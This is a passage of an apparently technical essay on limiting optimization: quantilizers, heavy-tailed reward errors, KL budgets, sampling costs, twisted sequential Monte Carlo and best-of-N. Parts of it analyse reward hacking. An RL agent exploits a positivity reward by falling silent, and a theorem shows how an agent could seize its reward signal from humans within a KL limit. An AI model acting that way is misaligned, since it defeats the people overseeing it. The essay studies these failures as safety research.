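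Probably the most serious restriction on Taylor's theorem is that ordinary human actions may have large effects on the distant future, good and bad, that nobody can foresee. Taylor recognized the problem, and MIRI lists it among the cases where quantilizers do badly.

### Heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what happens to true value as the threshold on an imperfect score rises. The score is U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is an error. The result depends on how quickly errors become less likely as they get larger. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if its probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows, as with financial returns. The normal distribution is *light-tailed*.

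Suppose V and X are independent, X is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense than the one above) and V has a much lighter tail. As the threshold t rises, the average of V given U ≥ t returns to its average under the prior, so extreme conditioning gets no more true value than no conditioning. This happens because a very high U nearly always comes from one huge error X, which is unrelated to V. If instead the tail of X falls off faster than any exponential, and V has no upper limit, the average of V given U ≥ t grows without limit as t rises.

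A simplified case shows the effect at ordinary thresholds. Suppose V follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and one output in 1,000 gets an undeserved bonus of 100 points. In the top 10%, only one output in 100 has the bonus, and the average true value is about 1.7. In the top 1%, one in ten has it, and the average rises to 2.4. In the top 0.1%, every output has it, so the average is 0. This result is a strong objection to conditioning in general, but it also supports the claim that mild conditioning is safer than strong conditioning, because the average falls only at high thresholds.

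Light tails don't guarantee success when the error depends on the true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example where the true value V is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score equals V when V is outside the range from −1 to 1, and otherwise has a normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The highest scores then come mostly from mediocre outputs with large positive errors, and the average true value falls back to 0 as the threshold rises.

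To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues measured the scores that two open reward models, which predict human preferences, gave to thousands of random and model-written texts. Most of the score distributions looked light-tailed, though one was ambiguous. They also searched directly for texts with absurdly high scores and found none worth exploiting. But Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found in earlier experiments that strong optimization against reward models eventually makes true quality worse. Kwa and colleagues think this happens because error and quality aren't independent. If so, the reassuring half of their theory, which assumes independence, rarely applies.

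### Why a KL budget is weaker than the 1/q bound

Chatbot developers usually limit optimization differently. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a model to get high scores from a reward model, with a penalty subtracted for its KL divergence from the original model. For conditioning, a limit on KL divergence is also a limit on bits, but for other kinds of optimization it allows much larger changes than the 1/q bound does.

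The reason is that KL divergence is an *average* log-ratio, while the quantilizer's bound limits the *largest* ratio. Suppose training moves a share α of the probability onto an event whose prior probability was p, where α is small but much larger than p. As Kwa and colleagues show, this costs approximately

α log2( α / p ) bits

If α is 1% and p is 10^-12, the number of bits used is 0.01 × log2(10^10), or about a third of a bit, but the event becomes 10 billion times as likely. A quantilizer that uses a third of a bit keeps the top 79% of the prior and can't make anything more than 1.26 times as likely, so the event would stay at roughly one in a trillion.

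A bound of 1/q on the probability ratio implies a KL divergence of at most log2(1/q) bits, but a small KL divergence doesn't limit the ratio for any particular event. This difference doesn't show up in conditioning, because every surviving outcome has the same ratio.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if scores under the original model are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model. Such a policy behaves normally almost all the time and very rarely produces something with an enormous score. A penalty on KL divergence alone doesn't rule out these policies, though Kwa and colleagues note that training may not find them and that a limit on the scores would prevent the problem.

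### Is a quantilizer just an optimizer with a short output?

Another objection is that quantilizing amounts to limiting what a perfect optimizer can output. On this view, a 2^-n-quantilizer scores about as high as a perfect optimizer that can write only n bits, up to a constant number of extra bits. AI risk researchers had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its outputs and were mostly dissatisfied with the idea. If the two approaches are equivalent, quantilizers are no better than restricting outputs.

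Suppose strategies are computer programs, and the prior generates each bit of a program by a coin flip. A particular n-bit program then has a prior probability of 2^-n, so every strategy in the top 2^-n of the prior is at least as good as the best n-bit program. The quantilizer therefore matches the optimizer. Conversely, an optimizer could match the quantilizer by using a pseudo-random generator to list strategies drawn from the prior. One of roughly the first 2^n will be in the top 2^-n, and writing down that strategy's position in the list takes only about n bits.

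This equivalence can fail if D describes human behavior, because an n-bit program can then be far less likely than 2^-n. A program that seizes control of a data center might take only 100 bits to write, but the probability that a person would do the same thing might be far below 2^-100. The top 2^-100 of the prior then need not include anything as good as that program, so the quantilizer may no longer match the optimizer. The other direction still holds if the optimizer can describe the human prior in few bits, but it shows only that the optimizer is at least as powerful as the quantilizer.

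The claim is also about scores, while the case for quantilizers is about harms the score leaves out. Two systems can have the same average score even if one picks at random from many ordinary plans and the other always uses a single strange plan. I reject the equivalence for a prior that describes people accurately. It is more convincing for a prior from a learned model, because a cautious learner may give every short program some probability.

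### What an imitator can't rule out

In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) develop this problem in detail. They consider a *trusted policy*, such as the behavior of careful humans, and a *base model* that learns to predict it. Developers then train an agent to get reward while staying close to the base model in KL divergence, hoping that this also keeps the agent close to the trusted policy.

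An agent that stays close to a base model trained on human behavior may still be far from the humans, because KL divergence doesn't work like ordinary distance. Suppose the humans never press a certain button, and a base model that otherwise matches them gives pressing it a probability of 1 in 1,000. The divergence of the humans from the base model is only about 0.0014 bits, and an agent that behaves exactly like the base model has a divergence of zero from it. Yet the agent's divergence from the humans is infinite, since it sometimes does what they never do. Good training makes the divergence of the humans from the model small, but this doesn't ensure that the model avoids everything the humans would avoid.

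Their main theorem concerns an idealized base model that considers every hypothesis a computer program could express. It gives each program a starting weight of 2^-length, so that shorter ones count for more, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule as it observes the humans. We can turn any hypothesis about how the humans behave into a new one by adding the instruction "Once event E has happened, do whatever gets a high reward." If the instruction adds Δ bits to the program, the new hypothesis starts with 2^-Δ times the weight of the original. Until E happens, the two make identical predictions, so no amount of data can change their relative weights.

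After E happens for the first time, the base model therefore assigns a probability of at least about 2^-Δ to reward-seeking behavior. An agent can adopt that behavior with a total KL divergence of about Δ bits from the base model, however long the behavior continues. Δ is small when the goal and the event have short descriptions, such as "maximize total reward" and "the first day of 2040". If the surest way to get reward is to take control of the reward signal away from humans, the agent can do this within a moderate KL limit, even if every human in the training data would have refused.

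More training data helps very slowly. As the data grows, fewer simple events remain unprecedented, so the next unprecedented event takes longer to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of this description grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare the problem to self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions after enormous amounts of driving.

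The theorem is also a problem for quantilizers, because their bound is relative to the same flawed base model. But a quantilizer's limit fails less badly than a KL limit. Suppose Δ is 30 bits and the base model gives the reward-seeking behavior a probability of 2^-30. A quantilizer limited to 10 bits over the agent's whole lifetime can raise this to at most 2^-20, or about one in a million. A KL limit of 10 bits allows the behavior more than a third of the time.

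To test whether something similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral, an open language model, was the base model and also played the student. A separate model rated how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received this rating as its reward. The researchers set a KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats (14 or 29 bits) for the whole conversation and built the agent so that it couldn't exceed the budget.

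The agent with 20 nats learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counts as neutral and earns a reward of 0.5. The agent used most of its budget in the first few exchanges. After a few silent turns, the base model predicts more silence, so continuing uses little of the budget. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which fits more rewarded empty replies into a conversation of fixed length. With 10 nats, it couldn't establish the pattern as reliably, but it used nearly all of its budget trying. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it judged the original model's teaching better than the 20-nat agent's 88.7% of the time and better than the 10-nat agent's 84.7% of the time.

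The same budget gives a lower divergence per word in longer conversations. Even so, empty replies were about as frequent as in shorter conversations with a budget of 10 nats, and more frequent with 20. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total divergence rather than the divergence per word.

They also guess that the agent moved further from real conversations than from Mixtral. Ten nats corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and they doubt that even that share of real teachers would answer a student with repeated silence. The guess is plausible for real lessons but less certain for internet text, which may include blank templates and damaged transcripts. The experiment also leaves part of the theory untested. The theorem's reward-seeking policy is simple because it gets a high reward, whereas silence is simple for other reasons. Mixtral also only roughly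 resembles the idealized learner. The experiment does show that an agent can incur a small penalty at the start and then stay in a pattern that its base model would rarely have begun.

Changing the measure of distance doesn't easily solve the problem. Total variation distance, for example, measures how much probability has moved, regardless of how unlikely its destination was. Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent with a limit on this distance raises the probability only of actions that maximize its reward, even if the base model imitates humans perfectly. A limit on KL divergence at least rules out actions that the base model gives zero probability.

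They propose changing the base model instead. Their *pessimistic* imitator keeps a set of the most credible hypotheses about the humans, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns it. Suppose three hypotheses give action A probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and action B probabilities of 0.8, 0.9 and 1. The imitator gives A a probability of 0 and B a probability of 0.8. With the remaining probability of 0.2, it asks a human for help.

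If the set includes the true model of the humans, the imitator never gives an action more probability than they do. Any KL budget relative to the imitator is therefore at least as strict as the same budget relative to the humans, and a policy within that budget cannot do anything the humans would never do. The set includes the true model with high probability if its cut-off is low enough. Requests for help become rare over time, since the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite.

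Nobody knows how to compute this imitator, even approximately, for realistic models. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might be a step towards it. They hesitate to recommend an ensemble where a catastrophe is possible, because it might leave out the hypothesis that matters. They also accept that keeping an agent close to human behavior limits how far it can surpass humans.

A more practical form of pessimism adjusts the score instead of the prior. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) does this for best-of-n, where the reward model may be accurate only for typical responses. It subtracts a penalty for unusual responses before choosing the best one, so an unusual response needs a much higher original score to be chosen. If the penalty is small for typical responses and large enough for unusual ones, the adjusted score never exceeds the true reward. The method therefore needs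 a reliable way to recognize unusual responses, and a new but excellent answer may look as unusual as an exploit.

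## Why strong planning by sampling is unaffordable

Even a planner that accepts the risks of strong conditioning has to find a plan that meets the condition. If it searches by sampling from the prior, each extra bit of optimization doubles the expected number of draws, so most ambitious goals would take far too many draws to be practical.

### Waiting for a success

Suppose each draw meets a condition E with probability P(E), independently of the others, and let m be the average number of draws up to the first success. The first draw always counts. With probability 1 − P(E) it fails, and the search starts again from nothing, so

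m = 1 + (1 − P(E)) × m

which gives m = 1/P(E). A condition of b bits therefore takes 2^b draws on average, and the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the cost.

At a thousand draws a second, the 1.1 trillion draws that the corridor needs on average take 35 years. The search can easily take longer, since there is a 37% chance that the first 1.1 trillion draws all fail, and reaching a 95% chance of success takes about 104 years. A computer a million times as fast would need only 18 minutes, but with 60 junctions instead of 40, it would need more than 36 years.

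In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn argues from this imbalance that quantilizers probably can't compete, and that developers who want better plans would do better to build bigger models and train them longer. The corridor example supports this. If training produces a prior that turns correctly 90% of the time, the average search takes 68 draws. Getting the same improvement from sampling alone would take 16 billion times as many draws. The argument is weaker for small amounts of selection, because four bits of selection take only 16 draws.

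Random actions are much less likely to reach some goals than the exit of the corridor. If someone presses the buttons of a video game at random for 20 minutes, the chance of beating even the first mini-boss can easily be below one in a googol (10^100), which is 332 bits. Conditioning random button presses on a high score is in theory as good as any optimizer, because the conditioned presses are those of a winning game. But at those odds, sampling would need more than 10^100 draws on average to find one success, and a trillion computers each making a trillion draws a second since the Big Bang would have made fewer than 10^42.

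A model trained on a million recordings of random play would do no better, because the recordings would almost certainly contain no win against the mini-boss. The model could predict typical games very accurately and still produce nonsense when a user conditions it on a win.

### Weighting the draws

Unlike rejection sampling, which throws away every draw that fails, *importance sampling* keeps all the draws. The planner draws from a convenient distribution, called the proposal, and weights each draw by its probability under the target distribution divided by its probability under the proposal. Weighted averages of the draws then estimate averages under the target.

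*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) proves roughly how many draws this takes. Let L be the KL divergence of the target from the proposal, in nats. Then about e^L draws are both necessary and sufficient for an accurate estimate, provided that the logarithm of the weight stays close to its average when the draws come from the target. If this logarithm typically varies by s around its average L, then e^L times a factor of around e^s is enough draws, and e^L divided by such a factor is too few. "Necessary" refers to the hardest quantity to estimate, which is the constant 1. Its estimate is the average of the weights, which should be 1 but probably won't be close to 1 with too few draws.

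When the prior is the proposal for conditioning, the weight is 1/P(E) for every history that meets the condition and 0 for all others. The logarithm of the weight is constant under the target, so the theorem's condition holds perfectly and L is log(1/P(E)). Importance sampling therefore needs about 1/P(E) draws, the same as rejection sampling. In the corridor, a billion draws is 10 bits too few, and the theorem gives at most a 1-in-32 chance of a good estimate. The real chance of seeing even one success is lower, about 1 in 1,000, but Chatterjee and Diaconis didn't try to make their error bounds as tight as possible.

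The theorem also covers softer targets. Suppose we draw from coin flips but want to estimate averages for a walker who turns correctly 90% of the time. Each junction adds 0.53 bits of divergence, so 40 junctions add about 21 bits, which corresponds to 2.5 million draws. This figure is only a rough guide because the log-weight varies by about 6 bits. A common older method, which sets the number of draws by the variance of the estimate, gives about 390 million. Under both methods, the number of draws grows exponentially with the length of the corridor.

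Importance sampling does let the planner choose any proposal. If the 90% walker is the proposal and the target is the exit, the divergence is 6 bits and the planner needs about 68 draws. Engineers who study rare failures often use the *cross-entropy method*, which searches a family of proposals for the one with the smallest divergence from the conditioned distribution. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) proves that a proposal at a divergence of L nats produces the rare event with probability at least e^-L, so a close proposal will produce successes often. But finding a proposal that already favors success may be as hard as the original problem.

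### A sampler that could solve every puzzle

There is also good reason to think that no method can sample quickly for every condition. If fair coin flips decide whether A, B and C are true, the logical formula "(A or B) and (not A or C) and (not B or not C)" is true for two of the eight possible assignments, the one where only B is true and the one where only B is false. Conditioning on the formula being true takes 2 bits, and every draw from the conditioned distribution is a solution to the formula.

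The same construction works for formulas with any number of variables. Suppose we had a fast method for sampling uniformly random assignments, conditioned on satisfying any given formula. If the formula has a solution, the sampler would return one. If it has none, the condition has probability zero and the sampler can't return a valid answer, which we would detect by quickly checking its output against the formula. The sampler would therefore solve the *satisfiability problem*, the problem of deciding whether a formula has a solution.

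Satisfiability is NP-complete, so a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, even among algorithms that can make random choices. The prior in this argument is just coin flips, so the difficulty comes entirely from the condition. Conditioning a language model is at least as hard, since a language model can represent the same coin flips. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) also describes exact sampling of this kind as intractable in general.

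However, this worst-case argument only rules out a sampler that is fast for every formula, and many formulas are easy. For example, the corridor can be written as the formula "turn 1 is left, and turn 2 is right", and so on for 40 turns. Anyone can solve it by reading it, but a rejection sampler still needs a trillion draws because it uses the formula only to check finished routes.

### Checking a plan before it is finished

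The best reply to the argument that sampling takes too many draws is that a planner can exploit this kind of structure. Suppose a reliable check after every five turns shows whether the walker is still on the correct route. The planner draws five turns at a time, keeps the first set that passes, and continues from there. Finding a set that passes takes 2^5 = 32 draws on average, and the route has eight sets, so the whole route takes an average of 8 × 32 = 256 draws.

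With checks, the planner still gets all 40 bits, but each of the eight sets can succeed separately, so the numbers of draws they need add up. Those numbers would multiply without checks, because all eight sets would have to succeed in the same draw.

| Turns between checks | Average number of draws |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80 |
| 5 | 256 |
| 10 | 4,096 |
| 20 | 2.1 million |
| 40 (only at the exit) | 1.1 trillion |

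*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves a similar result for scores that add up over a sequence. To beat the average score by a fixed margin, best-of-n on whole sequences needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with their length, while best-of-n on each symbol needs a number that doesn't depend on the length. For example, getting at least 36 of the 40 turns right takes about 11 million random routes. If the planner can score individual turns, the best of four draws at each junction is correct about 94% of the time, so 160 draws produce a route with an average of 37.5 correct turns. But the planner then has to run the scorer at every step, which can take too much compute to be practical if the scorer is a large model.

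Stepwise checks also work on real text. In *Self-Steering Language Models* (Grand, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2025), a capable model, GPT-4o, writes a short program for each task, and the program steers many copies of a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, through the task. The tasks include writing sentences with particular words in particular places and planning a trip under several constraints. The program scores each partial text as it grows, drops the unpromising ones and copies the others. For instance, if it forces the word "Glasgow" after "The year begins", the score collapses because the small model gives that combination a very low probability, and the program abandons the attempt.

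On the tightly constrained sentences and puzzles, the small model did better than GPT-4o working alone and came close to o1, a much more expensive reasoning model. This is strong evidence that structure can replace a lot of brute force. In tasks like these, a program can check an unfinished text by counting words or adding up prices. But nobody has a similar check for whether the first page of a research plan will lead to a discovery. Grand and colleagues also point out that methods of this kind have usually needed a ready-made scorer and a model with a non-negligible chance of producing correct outputs.

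### The exact rule for each step

A check that answers yes or no is a crude version of a more general tool. Bayes' rule, which gave the correct first turn of the corridor, works at every later step too. If h is the history so far and a is the next action,

P(a | h, E) = P(a | h) × P(E | h, a) / P(E | h)

So the planner should multiply the prior probability of each action by P(E | h, a) / P(E | h), the factor by which the action changes the chance of success. A planner that has this factor at every step produces an exact sample from the conditioned distribution in a single pass, without reaching a dead end.

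In the product of the factors along a complete history, each denominator cancels the numerator of the step before, which leaves P(E | complete history) / P(E). This is 1/P(E) if the history meets the condition and 0 if it doesn't, as conditioning requires. The logarithm of each factor is the number of bits that its step contributes.

A *look-ahead function* gives P(E | h) for any unfinished history h. The rest of the plan is drawn from the prior, so the function measures how often an ordinary continuation would succeed, not how well an expert could do from there. The value of a history is the average of the values one step later, weighted by the prior. A planner can therefore compute these values by working backwards from the finished histories, where the value is 1 or 0.

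This is practical when many histories lead to the same situation. In the corridor, all that matters is how many turns the walker has taken and whether they were all correct, so the calculation involves fewer than a hundred situations. In text, almost every beginning is a different situation, and the number of possible beginnings grows exponentially with length. For logical formulas, an exact look-ahead function would be at least as powerful as the impossible sampler, because multiplying P(E) by the number of assignments gives the number of solutions.

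### Twisted sequential Monte Carlo

A planner that can't compute the exact look-ahead function can use an estimate and correct for its errors. *Sequential Monte Carlo* builds many partial sequences, called particles, in parallel. At each step it extends and weights every particle, then draws a new set in proportion to the weights, which duplicates promising particles and drops poor ones. *Twist, Don't Tilt* (2026) explains that the standard version has no guidance along the way if the only condition concerns the finished sequence. The *twisted* version adds an estimated look-ahead function, called a twist, and weights each particle by how much its latest step raised the estimate.

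Zhao and colleagues apply this to language models, using a neural network as the twist. The network can guide the choice of particles, or it can change the choice of each word directly by multiplying the model's probability for the word by the estimated chance of success after it. The last weight uses the true condition instead of the estimate, so the method's estimate of P(E) is correct on average even with a poor twist, though individual estimates can then be very inaccurate. With a perfect twist, the leftover weights are constant and the samples match the target exactly. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) relies on the same property.

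In one experiment, researchers conditioned a small story-writing model on a classifier judging the story toxic with more than 99% confidence. Rejection sampling can need hundreds of thousands of stories to find one that qualifies, so the condition takes about 17 to 20 bits. Importance sampling from the original model generally found none in up to about 2,000 samples. Sequential Monte Carlo with a learned twist got close to the target distribution, but it needed many particles when the original model proposed the words. When the twist also changed the choice of each word, far fewer particles were enough, and copying the promising ones made no further difference.

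The results were much weaker for infilling, where the model has to supply missing text that fits what comes after it. Zhao and colleagues measured the KL divergence of the target from what each method produced in a single pass. For their main method, the divergence was 1.07 nats on a softer version of the toxicity task and 8.87 nats on infilling. By the theorem of Chatterjee and Diaconis, correcting the remaining error by importance sampling would take about 3 draws for the toxicity task and roughly 7,000 for infilling. The best method for infilling, at 4.90 nats, was a model trained to produce the target text directly, without a twist.

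Running a twist usually takes a modest amount of computation. According to *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025), a twist either has limited capacity or requires a second pass through a network for each word. In *Contrastive Distribution Matching for Amortized Sequential Monte Carlo in Discrete Diffusion* (2026), which concerns models that generate a sequence by gradually removing noise, a small twist attached to the main network adds less than 5% to that network's running time.

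### How good the look-ahead has to be

Small errors in a look-ahead function multiply over a long plan. Suppose the check after every five turns always passes the correct set but also passes 1% of the wrong ones. There are 31 wrong sets, so an average of 0.31 pass, and the planner keeps the correct set 76% of the time. It gets all eight sets right in about one attempt out of nine, which still takes very little compute. But if the check passes 20% of the wrong sets, the planner keeps the correct one only 14% of the time and gets all eight right about once in 7 million attempts.

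Sequential Monte Carlo can recover from some of these errors because it follows many particles at once. However, if the twist eliminates every good beginning early on, even correct weights at the end cannot bring them back. Zhao and colleagues chose their training method partly to avoid this. It heavily penalizes a twist for giving a low value to a beginning that is common under the target.

Someone also has to write the look-ahead function or train a neural network to learn it. A person who knows the route can write one for the corridor. Training a network is a form of amortization, and the method of Zhao and colleagues does this with examples that meet the condition. Such examples were rare in the toxicity experiment, so they used approximate ones from their own sampler. This worked at around 20 bits, but a success in the video game takes 332 bits, and the sampler would have no approximate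 examples to start from unless something rewarded partial progress towards the mini-boss. *Improving Constrained Language Generation via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) combines the method with self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs, so the prior changes.

The argument that strong planning by sampling takes too much compute therefore holds for planners that can recognize success only at the end, but not for planners with a good way to recognize progress. For a goal that nobody has reached before, though, knowing how to recognize progress may be most of what the planner was supposed to find.

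### When more samples stop helping

So far, we have assumed that the planner can identify every successful plan it samples. Real planners often rely on a learned scorer that makes mistakes. With such a scorer, more sampling can make the plans worse.

Suppose a scorer approves a correct plan whose prior probability is 2^-40, but also approves one bad plan in a million. After a million draws, the planner will probably have found an approved plan, which is almost certainly bad. Even with a trillion draws, it would find about a million bad approved plans for each good one. Conditioning on the scorer's approval therefore stops being useful at around 20 bits, where correct plans become as rare as the scorer's mistakes.

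*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem for language models. It measures the scorer's accuracy by ε, its root-mean-square error on outputs from the prior. It measures *coverage*, how well the prior covers the wanted behavior, by a coefficient C. C is the ratio of an output's probability under the wanted distribution to its probability under the prior, averaged over the wanted distribution, so a large C means poor coverage. When the wanted distribution is the prior conditioned on E, C is 1/P(E).

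Their first result applies to every method that works by drawing outputs and scoring them, however many it draws. In the worst case, its average true reward falls short of the wanted distribution's by at least

¼ × ε × √C

With C = 1/P(E), this minimum loss doubles with every two bits. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the scorer is typically off by 0.01. The minimum loss is then 0.025 at C = 100 (6.6 bits) and 0.25 at C = 10,000 (13.3 bits). The loss grows because a scorer with a small average error can still be far off on a few outputs. If its typical error is 0.01, it may be completely wrong about one output in 10,000, and a condition of 13.3 bits can select exactly those outputs.

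Huang and colleagues prove a bound on the loss from best-of-N that has two terms. The first is proportional to C/N, apart from a logarithmic factor, and shrinks as N grows, because more draws are more likely to include a good output. The second, ε√N, grows because more draws also turn up more of the scorer's mistakes. Performance can therefore rise at first and then fall. When Huang and colleagues tested best-of-N on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy improved with the first increases in N and later declined, even while the scores kept rising.

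They propose *inference-time pessimism*, which makes an output more likely in proportion to how far its score exceeds a threshold. Much like a quantilizer, it can raise any output's probability only by a limited factor. The planner sets this limit separately from the number of draws, so extra draws can't push performance below a guaranteed level. In the worst case, the method comes within a constant factor of the best possible result, which best-of-N can't always do. But the guaranteed level still falls as C grows, so the method protects against the scorer's errors without making up for missing coverage.

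*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026), a later paper that shares an author with the earlier one, finds that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal when success is measured by win rate instead of average reward, and the scorer by how often it ranks two ordinary outputs correctly. Sriraman and Block also report that in the earlier experiments, well-tuned best-of-N mostly did better than the pessimistic method or needed fewer samples. I find their measures closer to how developers train and test scorers, but their disagreement with the earlier paper is about which method is best at a moderate N. Both papers conclude that best-of-N can exploit the scorer's errors when N is large, and Sriraman and Block propose their own correction.

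A perfect scorer wouldn't solve the coverage problem either. According to *Best-of-Tails* (2026), this kind of sampling assumes that the original model already gives good outputs a non-negligible probability. To go further, researchers usually change what the model proposes, for instance by adding worked examples to the prompt, training the model further, or sampling from a sharpened version that favors its likelier outputs.

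### Measuring the bits of a rare event

Sampling from the prior often can't even show how many bits a goal would take. If a million draws contain no success, we can be 95% confident that the probability is below about three in a million, so the goal takes at least 18 bits. But we can't tell from those draws whether it takes 19 bits or 332.

Beh and colleagues show that as a probability p shrinks towards zero, the ratio of its estimate from n draws to its true value approaches 1 if and only if n × p grows without limit. At n × p = 1, the estimate is zero 37% of the time. At n × p = 100, it is typically within about 10% of the true value. Measuring a 40-bit event this accurately would take 110 trillion draws, a hundred times as many as finding one example takes.

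A good look-ahead function also reduces the computation needed to estimate P(E). The twisted method of Zhao and colleagues produces an estimate of P(E) along with its samples. The average logarithm of this estimate is a lower bound on log P(E), and a second version of the calculation gives an average that is an upper bound. Both bounds approach the true value as the number of particles grows. The upper bound requires at least one exact sample that meets the condition, so it isn't available for an event that nobody can produce.

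The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, has tested other methods. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* describes experiments on small language models with one, two or four layers. Each method was used to estimate how often a model would rank a particular word as the most likely next word, given random text of some kind, such as Python code or English words in random order. The true probabilities lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, or 17 to 30 bits. Each method was limited to about 65,000 runs of the model, so plain sampling would almost always have given an estimate of zero.

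Two of the methods used importance sampling: they changed the random inputs to favor text that made the target word more likely, then corrected for the change with weights. The other two recorded the model's internal activity or its output scores on ordinary inputs and extrapolated to rare values, without looking for a successful input. The better of these split the internal activity into two parts and treated them as independent, so that every first part could be paired with every second part. This turns 65,000 samples into about 4 billion artificial combinations, enough to detect an event with a probability of one in a billion.

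Both importance sampling methods did better than the pairing method. The simplest method, which fitted a normal distribution to the gap between the target word's score and the highest score, was barely better than always giving the same answer. ARC adjusted every method's estimates with a fitted formula before comparing them, so the results are better evidence of how the methods rank than of how accurate their raw estimates were. The probabilities tested are also far from those a planner needs, because the experiments covered single words and inputs whose words were independent, while a plan is a long text in which each part depends on the rest.

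ARC is nevertheless more interested in extrapolation, because it could work where nobody can find an example. One such case is SHA-256, a standard function that turns any input into a scrambled string of 256 bits. If we treat the output as random, we can easily estimate that a random input has a 2^-256 probability of producing one particular string. But no known method can find such an input in a realistic amount of time, so knowing how many bits an outcome takes doesn't provide a way to reach it.

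## Training a model to produce the improbable outcome directly

Developers have three main ways to do the search for a plan during training, so that the model's ordinary output already meets the condition. They can train the model on past records labeled with their outcomes, reward it for success while penalizing it for moving away from the prior, or repeatedly select its best outputs and retrain it on them.

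### Learning from labeled outcomes

Developers train a decision transformer by labeling every move in recorded games with the points the player scored from that move on. The model learns to predict the move from the situation and the label. A user who wants strong play starts with a high target and lowers it by one after each point won. *RvS* (2021) places many such methods in one framework, where the label can also be a goal that the player reached.

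Goal labels let developers train a model on failed attempts. If a walker ends up at the wrong door, developers can relabel the record with that door as the goal, making it a successful example of how to get there.

With unlimited data, the model would learn the previous section's exact rule for each step, with a score in place of the exit. Training builds the look-ahead function into the model, so it needs no particles or checks when it plays. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the same rule to several scores at once, so a user could ask for high profit and few accidents together. But if one record in 100 meets the profit target and, independently, one in 100 meets the safety target, only one in 10,000 meets both, so the number of bits the request takes is the sum of the bits for each target.

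### Rewarding success and penalizing distance

A developer who can score the model's own outputs can use reinforcement learning instead. Reward alone causes a problem that Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call distribution collapse. A language model that maximizes average reward ends up producing only the highest-scoring text, or a few tied ones, even if the reward perfectly captures what people want. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for KL divergence from the original model. If p is the prior, q the trained model and r(x) the reward for output x, training maximizes

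J(q) = average of r(x) under q − β × KL(q ‖ p)

where β sets how much reward it takes to justify a given departure. The best possible q has a simple form:

q*(x) = p(x) × e^(r(x)/β) / Z

Here Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the optimum, solve the formula for the reward, which gives r(x) = β log(q*(x)/p(x)) + β log Z. When we substitute this into J(q), the terms with p cancel, and what remains is

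J(q) = β log Z − β × KL(q ‖ q*)

The first term is the same for every q. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when q equals q*, so J(q) is highest there.

If the reward in the corridor is 1 for reaching the exit and 0 otherwise, the optimum q* multiplies the odds of reaching the exit by e^(1/β). At β = 1, the walker reaches it about once in 400 billion attempts. At β = 0.036, the factor is about 2^40, and the walker succeeds about half the time. As β approaches zero, q* approaches the prior conditioned on success, so planning by conditioning is a limiting case of this kind of training.

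Korbak and colleagues conclude that aligning a language model involves two separate jobs: choosing the target distribution and producing samples from it. Rejection sampling and reinforcement learning are two ways to do the second. The separation helps diagnose failures, since a bad result can come from a target that leaves out something people care about or from a poor approximation to a good target.

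KL(q ‖ q*) penalizes a model q heavily for producing outputs that the target q* rules out, but only lightly for leaving out some of the outputs the target allows. Suppose the target is the prior given success, and two equally likely routes reach the exit. A model that always takes the same route is 1 bit from the target, while a model that takes both equally often but fails once in a trillion attempts is infinitely far from it. Developers therefore need a softer target than strict conditioning, and may still lose some variety in the model's outputs.

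Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that their account doesn't yet explain a pattern from earlier experiments, where average reward rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, so that doubling the gain took about four times the divergence. The pattern does follow in the simple case where rewards under the prior are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. There, q* raises the average reward by σ²/β at a divergence of σ²/(2β²) nats, so the gain is σ times the square root of twice the divergence. This result applies to models that have reached the optimum for some β, and doesn't explain why a model would follow the same curve during training.

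The formula for q* gives the target of training, but training may not reach it. Reinforcement learning samples outputs from the current model and makes the better ones more likely. In the corridor with a pass-or-fail reward, the model has nothing to learn from until its first success, which takes as many attempts as rejection sampling would. Developers have to give partial credit or start from a model that already succeeds sometimes.

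Outcome labels can in principle lead to the same q*. The appendix of *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* describes a user who draws a target score at random and then asks a decision transformer for a game with that score. The probability of drawing a score is proportional to its prior probability times an exponential of the score. When β is small, though, the drawn score will usually be one that almost no recorded game has.

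### Selecting and retraining in rounds

The third method first trains an online decision transformer on human games, then adds games the model plays itself to the training data. A percentile target rises as the model's play improves.

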